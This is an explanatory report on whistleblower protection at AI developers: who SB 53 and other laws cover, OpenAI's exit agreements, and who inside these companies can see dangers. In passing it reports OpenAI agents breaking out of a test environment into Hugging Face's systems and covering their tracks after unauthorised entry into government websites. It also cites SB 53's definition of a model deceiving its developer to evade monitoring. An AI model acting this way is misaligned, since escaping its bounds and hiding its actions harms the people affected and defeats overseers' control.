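# Who should whistleblower laws protect at AI developers? Employees, contractors, auditors and non-safety staff

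## What does a whistleblower law do, and why does it matter who is covered?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, usually their own, to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid the organisation to punish them for it. Congress has passed such laws for workers in railways, food plants and nuclear power, but not for those at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of the debate over AI whistleblowing since 2024 has been about whom a law for these companies should protect. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, gives its special protection to employees with certain safety duties. A bill pending in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect all employees and also independent contractors, who work for a company under contract without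 being its employees. Some advocates would also include outside testers whom no developer pays.

### Retaliation and its remedies

Lawyers call the forbidden punishment "retaliation". It can be dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or the loss of a contract, if the employer imposes it because of the report.

Nobody knows exactly how common retaliation is, since there is no register of people who spoke up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with dates from 1978 to 2020, and found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them. They give ranges because the sources did not settle every case. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 percent, followed by unjust dismissal at 20 to 30 percent. Famous cases are probably not typical, so these numbers are a poor guide to what happens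 to an ordinary worker who emails a compliance officer. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the sample leaves out people who stayed quiet out of fear. Fear of retaliation weighed on at least 43 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample, all of whom reported anyway.

The usual remedy is meant to put the worker back where they were before the retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that investigates many of these complaints, checks whether the employee did something the law protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took action against the employee, and the protected act motivated or contributed to that action. If the evidence supports the complaint and the two sides do not settle, OSHA generally orders the employer to give the job back, pay lost wages and restore benefits. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*,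 a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that other whistleblowers can sue for compensation or their old job.

Motive can be very hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the allegation, and an outsider has no way to tell which account is right.

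### Who, what, to whom, and on what belief

A whistleblower law protects a report only if it meets four conditions, and a report that meets them all is called a protected disclosure. The law's drafters have to decide who may report (the personal scope) and what they may report (the material scope). The material scope might cover only breaches of law, or also dangers that break no law. The drafters also have to decide who may receive a report, which might be a regulator, a manager, the company's board or, more rarely, the press. Finally, they have to decide how sure the whistleblower must be. Most laws require a reasonable belief, so a worker who had good grounds but turned out to be mistaken is still protected.

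Personal scope differs from the other parts of a whistleblower law because a whistleblower who falls outside it cannot make up for that by being careful. Suppose an employee and an independent contractor test the same model at a Californian AI company, and both discover that the company has lied to a federal agency about the results. Both tell the agency, and a week later the company dismisses the employee and cancels the contractor's contract. The employee can sue under California's general whistleblower statute, and can win even if the suspicion was wrong, provided it was reasonable. The contractor has no claim under that statute, even if the report was accurate, the lie was serious and the evidence was strong. The contractor might find some other basis for a lawsuit, perhaps in the contract itself.

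### The American patchwork

No general federal whistleblower law protects American workers in private industry. Congress has instead legislated subject by subject, sometimes after the harm was done. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008. OSHA alone enforces more than 20 such laws, on subjects including airlines, lorries, consumer products, pipelines, railways, securities, tax and money laundering, but not AI.

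One of these laws may still protect someone at an AI company, depending on what they report. A complaint to OSHA about a workplace hazard is protected in any industry, and securities law may cover a report that the company has deceived its investors. A warning that a new model could help someone attack a power grid does not obviously fit under any of these laws. Sayidali and colleagues write that private-sector protections are generally tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that warnings about AI safety generally fall outside them.

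The Whistleblower Protection Act sets a broader standard for federal employees. It protects those who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The act does not apply to private companies, but a few laws for private industry come close to its standard, such as the one that protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

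State laws fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. LawAI points to Illinois, which protects any employee who reports an activity they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. New York also protects warnings of danger, and it covers contractors. Most states protect only reports of legal violations. In many states, judge-made law also bars employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Firing someone for whistleblowing often qualifies, but even a worker with a good lawyer can struggle to predict whether a court will agree, so this protection offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to risk their career.

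### California Labor Code section 1102.5

California is the most important state for AI because most frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies in every industry and is the default protection for most people who work on these models.

The law is strong in several respects. Its text, as reproduced on FindLaw, bars an employer from retaliating against an employee who discloses information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects testimony to a public body that is holding an inquiry. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. Employers also may not retaliate because they suspect that an employee may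 be about to report, or because an employee refused to take part in something illegal. These protections apply even when reporting is part of the employee's job, a situation in which some other laws and courts have given less protection.

A worker who wins may get the job and benefits back, according to a workplace notice from CSUSB, a California state university. The court can award legal fees, and the employer may have to pay the worker a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The statute still lets employers act against staff who disclose trade secrets.

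But section 1102.5 protects only employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this as a serious gap for AI, because frontier companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The section does, however, count a "client employer" as an employer. This is the Labor Code's term for a business that gets its workers through a labour supplier, so a supplier's employee may have a claim against the company where they work. A self-employed tester would first have to persuade a court that they were really an employee.

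The statute's other limit is that the report must concern a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. This limit matters less in most industries, where decades of accidents have led to many safety rules and a dangerous act will often break one of them. AI has few such rules. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares AI with Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. Courts took years to decide whether Napster's service was legal, and by then new services with slightly different technology had appeared. The Supreme Court did not settle the legal status of those services until 2005.

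They also work through a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that beats its competitors, and a routine internal test shows that users who get around its safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and it publicly misdescribes the test results. An inventive prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, since the United States has some very broad criminal statutes. But until a disaster happens, it is uncertain at best whether the company has broken the law, so an employee who confidentially reported the results to a government agency could not count on any protection if the company fired them.

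Something close to this has since happened. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

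SB 53 closed part of the gap. It made certain false safety statements illegal at the largest developers, and it protects employees with certain safety duties who report catastrophic risks that break no law. Engineers and lawyers at the same companies who lack those duties still have no protection under California's statutes for reporting such risks, so they are about as exposed as contractors when they do.

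### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

These gaps interested mainly specialists until May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the papers that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to a passage of her article quoted by the programmer Willison, the agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, put nearly $2 million at risk.

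OpenAI quickly backed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the equity terms, though Gizmodo reported that leaked documents containing such terms bore his and other senior executives' signatures. On 23 May the company told former staff in a memo, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel" any vested units. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for agreements in which the promise was mutual.

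This changed company policy but not the law. Bullock and Arnold observe that any other developer could still propose similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee who does not know that, or cannot afford to find out, will probably stay silent. The affair also exposed a weakness in the usual remedies. Reinstatement and back pay suit someone who has lost a job, but the people OpenAI put under pressure had already left and stood to lose money instead.

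On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eight were former staff, seven from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. Of the five current employees, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Two of the former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that AI companies hold much information about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it, which leaves current and former employees among the few people able to hold them to account. They said that confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking out, and that whistleblower law offered too little protection because it focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated". They asked the companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over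 risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked the companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. This went well beyond section 1102.5, which does not list the press or the public among the recipients of protected disclosures.

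The letter's requests were more modest about who should be covered. They refer throughout to "current and former employees" and do not mention contractors, suppliers' staff or outside evaluators.

### Broad or narrow coverage

Legislators who wanted to protect whistleblowers at AI developers had to decide whom to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, discusses this choice. Most existing protections in private industry cover all of a company's employees. Extending them to contractors and third parties may make developers more accountable, but the working group expected it to cost more as well, because companies might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, rejects that reasoning about cost.

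Leaks are the other worry. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and might help hostile governments or criminals reproduce a dangerous capability. This is mainly an argument for limiting what people may disclose and to whom. But it also affects who should be covered, since each additional group with a protected right to pass on confidential information is another way it could leak.

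A whistleblower law can only bring in evidence from people who have some, which is a reason for broad coverage. A law for employees alone might miss few whistleblowers or many. At least 90 percent of those Beri and Baker studied were employees of the organisation they reported, but they also cite a figure of 62 percent from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, whose programme accepts tips from outsiders. One of the few outsiders in their own sample was Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Narrow coverage spares developers some burden and keeps secrets in fewer hands, but how much evidence it loses depends on how much the people it leaves out can see.

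## Who at an AI developer is in a position to see a danger?

One argument for narrow coverage is that only a few specialists see a model's dangers at first hand, so a law that protects only them loses little evidence. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, would agree with the premise. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, they wrote, "Those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else."

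Although some dangers probably come to light only when a specialist designs a test for them, others would show up first in training data, a server log, a draft press release or a customer's chat, and most of the people who look at those things are not safety specialists.

### From data collection to everyday use

A developer starts by collecting text, images and code, much of it from the internet. The engineers who collect it can see whether it includes pirated books, private medical records or instructions for growing dangerous viruses. They can also see whether it includes the questions from the company's own safety tests, in which case a good score on those tests means little. The company's lawyers know which sources it chose to use despite legal doubts. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who helped gather training data for OpenAI's GPT-4, left in 2024 and publicly accused the company of breaking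 copyright law. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covers the copyright claims and the resignation of a colleague who worked on safety.

Data labellers, who start work a little later, write sample answers and rank the model's answers, and the developer then trains the model to produce more answers like those they ranked highly. Labellers read the scoring instructions, so they would know if the company had told them to reward answers that flatter the user over accurate ones. But each labeller sees only a small part of the work and may not know whose model it is.

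During a training run, infrastructure engineers keep thousands of chips running for weeks or months. SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and these engineers would be among the first to know if a company had understated its total. Only specialists can see other problems at this stage. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of trouble. Part of Korbak's job at OpenAI was to find out why this had become harder with the company's Astra models. An infrastructure engineer would probably not have noticed the change.

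Safety staff see dangers most clearly during testing, when they measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Hired red-teamers have the same view, as do outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) names accountants, consultants, security auditors and law firms as other outsiders who could check whether a company follows its own safety rules. It also cites research from other fields suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about breaches they never mentioned to senior management.

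Testers often don't know what happened after they reported a danger. A tester can establish that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, write it up and never learn who read the report. The product manager who sat in the launch meeting may know that the executives read it and released the model anyway. A regulator would want to hear from both, because each knows only part of what happened.

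Security engineers know who can copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and whether anyone has done so. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI fired some members of its insider risk team, which was meant to prevent such leaks, according to Zafar in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*.

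Sometimes nobody sees the danger in time. Four advocacy groups are suing the largest developers over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI did not find out until days later. If that is correct, the safety staff did not know before anyone else, and an engineer watching network traffic would have had the best chance of catching it. Outsiders have also discovered such incidents. On 1 October, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling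 ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

As release approaches, product, policy, legal and communications staff learn what the company is about to tell customers, investors and regulators, which the testers may not know. Only someone who knows both the test result and the public statement can recognise that the statement is false. The lawyer who drafts a regulatory filing is one of the few who might know both, but lawyers' duty of confidentiality to their clients makes it harder for them to report what they know. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his OpenAI equity, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over which research on AI risk was appropriate to publish. If he was right, those staff knew which findings the company did not publish.

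After release, the evidence comes from what people do with the model. Support staff and the teams that look for abuse see this, and apparently so do workers at other companies. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at third-party firms review millions of conversations. Their complaint is about privacy, but if the allegation is true, the first person to read a chat in which the model helps somebody plan an attack could easily work for a supplier rather than for OpenAI.

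### How much of this work outsiders do

No developer seems to publish the share of its work done by non-employees. San Francisco Public Press writes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry but gives no number. Sayidali and colleagues write that employees do much of the serious testing and that outsiders do "a large proportion", also without giving a number.

The hard figures are old or partial. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 employees across the whole company, not just in its AI work. OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI also had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

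Headcounts are a crude guide to who sees danger, because forty people who rank chatbot answers all day may come across less of it than one contractor who spends a week trying to get a model to design a pathogen. Outsiders clearly do some of the most revealing work, but nobody can yet say how much a law that protects only employees would leave out.

### Safety work without a safety team

Many employees see very little. An engineer who works on billing software at Anthropic, for example, has no special insight into biological weapons. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who carry out a company's safety rules and almost everyone else, including senior managers, the board and "employees with limited visibility". This is good evidence that knowledge is concentrated, though they also warn that the relevant information may be scattered across several teams or departments.

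The work of assessing risks can also move between teams. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given parts of the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI disputes this. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson says that the team still exists and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

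Mixing safety work into ordinary engineering may well be good for safety, since people who build a model can fix problems that a separate team can only point out. But it also means that more ordinary engineers will know about dangers, which makes the staff who see risks harder to identify by team or job title.

### Who exposes fraud

No one has counted who reports dangers at AI companies, so the best statistics are about fraud in other industries. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites a 2018 law review article for the figures that whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud in those industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits.

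A 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, covered 1,921 fraud cases. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, about three times as many as internal audit did. Employees supplied 52 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. By these figures, a hotline open only to employees would miss many tips.

However, the association studies people who defraud their own employer, by padding expenses or stealing stock. The company is the victim and is usually grateful for the tip. Someone who reports that an AI company has hidden a test result is accusing the company itself and takes a much greater risk.

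A better comparison is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed only 17 percent of them. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent, with the rest spread over analysts, short sellers and others. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. So how many employees come forward depends heavily on what they stand to gain or lose, as well as on what they know.

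Some differences between AI risk and fraud suggest that specialist staff would make more of the useful reports, while others suggest that outsiders would. A fraud has usually already happened, breaks a law, and leaves traces in the accounts that any competent bookkeeper could follow. A warning about a model is often a prediction, and it may take a specialist to make it, which would give safety staff a larger share of the useful reports than accountants have in fraud. Customers can tell when a supplier has overcharged them, but they cannot notice a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. However, AI developers routinely invite outsiders to attack their models, whereas few companies let outsiders attempt fraud as a test. These statistics also leave out frauds that nobody discovered, and a similar count for AI would miss unreported dangers.

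### Beri and Baker's thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowing cases from many industries with AI in mind, and these cases give a fuller picture of the people involved. They took the names from two lists, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. They spent roughly one and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to record 58 details.

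The whistleblowers were 45 years old on average, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Roughly 80 percent of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and executives alone made up at least a third of the sample. Beri and Baker suggest that executives appear so often because they have the most access to information. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing, and between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in it.

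At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and money played some role for 27 percent, though few of them could hope for an official reward. Half first raised the matter inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually took it to someone outside, most of them while they still worked there. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and improved those of 17 to 30 percent.

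Beri and Baker acknowledge their study's weaknesses. Their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot be used to compare them with colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet, or who spoke up and got nowhere. The tilt towards famous cases also matters, because an executive who resigns in protest is probably more likely to become famous than a temp who does the same. The sample is also small, at 30 people. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing, at 23 percent of cases, and only six people, or 20 percent, reported safety violations, the category closest to AI danger. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, many more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

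The most useful figure for choosing between narrow and broad coverage would be the share of the sample who held safety or compliance jobs, but the paper does not give it. The paper does offer some evidence that seniority and general access matter. A law that protected only technical safety specialists would leave out many people who resemble the executives in the sample.

### Who has spoken up at AI companies

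There are too few known cases at AI companies for statistics, but in most of them the person's job is on record. Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI. William Saunders worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, until he resigned in February 2024. San Francisco Public Press reports that he had grown increasingly concerned about the company's aggressive pursuit of human-level AI. Both men had safety jobs in the ordinary sense, and both later signed the Right to Warn letter.

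Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, also had safety jobs. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang had helped lead the programme that wrote formal arguments for the safety of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and The Straits Times reports that the matter involved an outside organisation that evaluates models. The three reply that they followed the working norms of the time, and that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI has since denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, because when a company works closely with outside evaluators, consulting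 them and leaking to them may be hard to tell apart.

OpenAI had accused employees of leaking before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had earlier been on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what either man had allegedly leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*), so it is hard to say whether these were whistleblowing cases.

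Google's best-known cases are those of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team. The team studied harms such as bias. Gebru left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models, partly for their environmental impact. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Mitchell protested, and Google then dismissed her, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules. Their job was to find harms, but mostly not the catastrophic kind that SB 53 covers.

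Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026, is harder to classify. She was vice president of product policy, though newspapers called her a safety executive, and her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people may use OpenAI's products. Futurism reports that she told colleagues she opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and that OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence. The company still says it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her job certainly concerned safety, but it is doubtful that it concerned disasters that could kill more than 50 people.

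Others did not have safety jobs. Balaji worked on data. Devin Kim was an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, on the post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable chatbot. Kim is suing the company in California, and *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) summarises his complaint. Kim says he warned the company's leaders that weak safeguards on its chatbot, Grok, could let it discriminate against people or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety findings to the leadership. The company had not responded publicly when Mullick wrote. If Kim's account is true, it is the clearest example so far of someone outside a safety team who saw a potentially catastrophic risk through his ordinary work, which was on the part of the model where the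 safeguards go.

Some people have resigned or posted their worries online. KFGO, an American radio station, noted two cases at OpenAI in the week the news of Beiermeister's dismissal broke. A researcher quit over the company's advertising plans, which she thought could lead to the manipulation of users, and an engineer wrote of feeling an "existential threat" from AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. People can raise such general concerns without inside knowledge of a particular model, and a whistleblower law would rarely apply.

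Roughly half of the people named here worked on AI safety in the narrow sense. Safety staff are a small part of any developer's workforce, so this high proportion fits the view that they see the most. But it could also arise because people who worry about AI tend to seek out safety jobs, and reporters who want to know about AI danger tend to call safety researchers. None of the people named is a contractor, data labeller or outside evaluator. Perhaps people in those roles see less, but they also have shorter contracts, less money and fewer press contacts, so they may be absent only because they keep quiet.

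## Should protection depend on having a safety job?

Roughly half of the people known to have spoken up at AI companies had safety jobs, and SB 53 gives people in such jobs stronger rights than their colleagues. A safety researcher in California can warn the state's Attorney General that a model might help someone kill thousands of people, and the company may not punish the researcher for it, even if it has broken no law. A product manager who sends the same warning is protected only if it also reveals something he reasonably believes is illegal.

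### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, helps whistleblowers in two ways. First, it places new duties on AI developers. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so every employee may now report a breach of those duties. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people outside safety work. Second, it protects a new kind of disclosure, but only for a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing ...". A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken any law.

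The new duties give ordinary employees a fair amount to report. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. It must publish a report with each new model and notify California's Office of Emergency Services of any critical safety incident within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a marketing employee discovers that the company skipped a test it committed to in its framework, she can report that to the state and sue if the company fires her for it.

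A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count, however large. The definition also excludes harm from information that is already public and from lawful activity of the federal government.

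A "critical safety incident" is any of four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property. The second is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

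All this applies only to frontier developers, the companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework and an anonymous internal channel for reports.

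The statute creates no register of these companies, and developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. San Francisco Public Press counts Anthropic among the large firms subject to the law. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very probably all qualify as large, since training runs have kept growing and all three have ample revenue. Someone at a smaller company may not know whether the law applies to their employer. LawAI also notes that the law protects only people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law. This presumably excludes most staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

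### Who is "responsible for" a risk?

SB 53 does not explain what makes an employee responsible for a risk. A narrow reading would cover only a developer's safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. A wide reading would cover anyone whose work helps prevent one of the four kinds of incident. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide.

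Suppose a security engineer finds that hundreds of her colleagues can copy the weights of a model that gives expert help with nerve agents, and the company refuses to fix this. She is not a covered employee on the narrow reading, because she works in information security and not on the safety team. She is covered on the wide reading, because her job is to prevent unauthorised access to weights, which is one of the four incidents.

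She would probably win. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents separately for companies' duty to report them and for whistleblowers, and only the whistleblower definition includes a theft of weights that causes loss of property without hurting anyone. The theft is arguably a loss of property in itself. The danger she reports must also amount to a catastrophic risk, and it could, because the definition of that term includes risks from how a company stores a model.

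A product manager has a weaker case. Suppose he hears in a launch meeting that the same model failed its safety tests, and the executives decide to release it anyway. His job is to release the product. He could argue that he also manages risk, because a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments before a release, and he takes part in that review. That argument might succeed if the framework requires his approval. If he only attends the meeting, a court would probably find that other people there were responsible for managing the risk.

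He might still have something illegal to report. If the framework rules out releasing a model with those results, or if the company tells the public that the tests went well, he can report a breach of SB 53 like any other employee. So his protection depends on how specific the company makes its promises. A framework that commits executives only to "consider" test results before a release gives him very little to report. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million may not have a framework at all.

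Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him after he warned about its chatbot's safeguards, falls between these two. SB 53 cannot help him because the company dismissed him before the law took effect. Someone in his position today would have to show that training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests counts as "addressing" risk. That seems a fair description of the work, even if the engineer's job title has nothing to do with safety.

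A judge could find support for either reading. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the wider reading. But the Legislature plainly meant to treat covered employees differently from everyone else, and a reading that covered nearly the whole company would make that distinction pointless.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide which employees are covered before any judge does. Employees who do not get a notice may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they are not covered.

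### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The words "assessing, managing, or addressing", which exclude most employees from SB 53's special protection, come from the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an earlier AI safety bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In that bill, they extended protection to people outside the company. *SB 1047* used an existing Labor Code definition of "employee" with no condition about the person's job. It then added corporate officers, and also contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". An accountant on the payroll was therefore covered automatically, but a contractor had to work on risk.

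When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected that a focus on only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing. The bill's whistleblower rules were not the reason for the veto.

He then set up the working group that wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025. The working group suggested that legislators could consider protecting good-faith reports about more than illegal activity, since releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal. It was less definite about who should be able to report. San Francisco Public Press reads it as recommending protection for contractors and third parties as well as employees, which slightly overstates its position, since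 it only weighed that option against covering employees alone. SB 53 protects a narrower group than either option would have.

The bill started out broad. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes a March draft that protected employees, with no mention of a job test. The bill's sponsors told the committee that "AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know" if a product posed a serious danger, and that group is much larger than safety staff. The committee received no opposition in time for its April hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

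The bill became more controversial in July, when Wiener added most of the duties to publish safety information. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that whistleblowers might abuse their protection, compromising a developer's trade secrets and reputation. They complained that the phrase "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing critical risk" could cover anyone who tests models or works on trust and safety. They seem to have read the phrase as limiting everyone's protection. But San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, so the phrase probably still had the same function as in SB 1047.

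The trade groups also disliked the bill's use of "employee" for contractors, which they thought might cause trouble in later disputes about who is an employee. They suggested a new term, "covered person", for both employees and contractors.

Contractors were apparently still in the bill on 2 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a summary of that day's text for members of the Assembly, mentions protection for "employees and contractors", though this may have been copied from the July analysis. The amendments of 5 September removed contractors and added the term "covered employee". The final law therefore has a special term much like the one the trade groups proposed, but it leaves out contractors, whom their term would have included. The new term also requires an employee to be "responsible for" the risk, where the trade groups' letter used "involved with".

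The amendments also changed what people could report. In the July draft, it was enough that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Since September, the whistleblower must reasonably believe that there is a specific and substantial danger resulting from such a risk.

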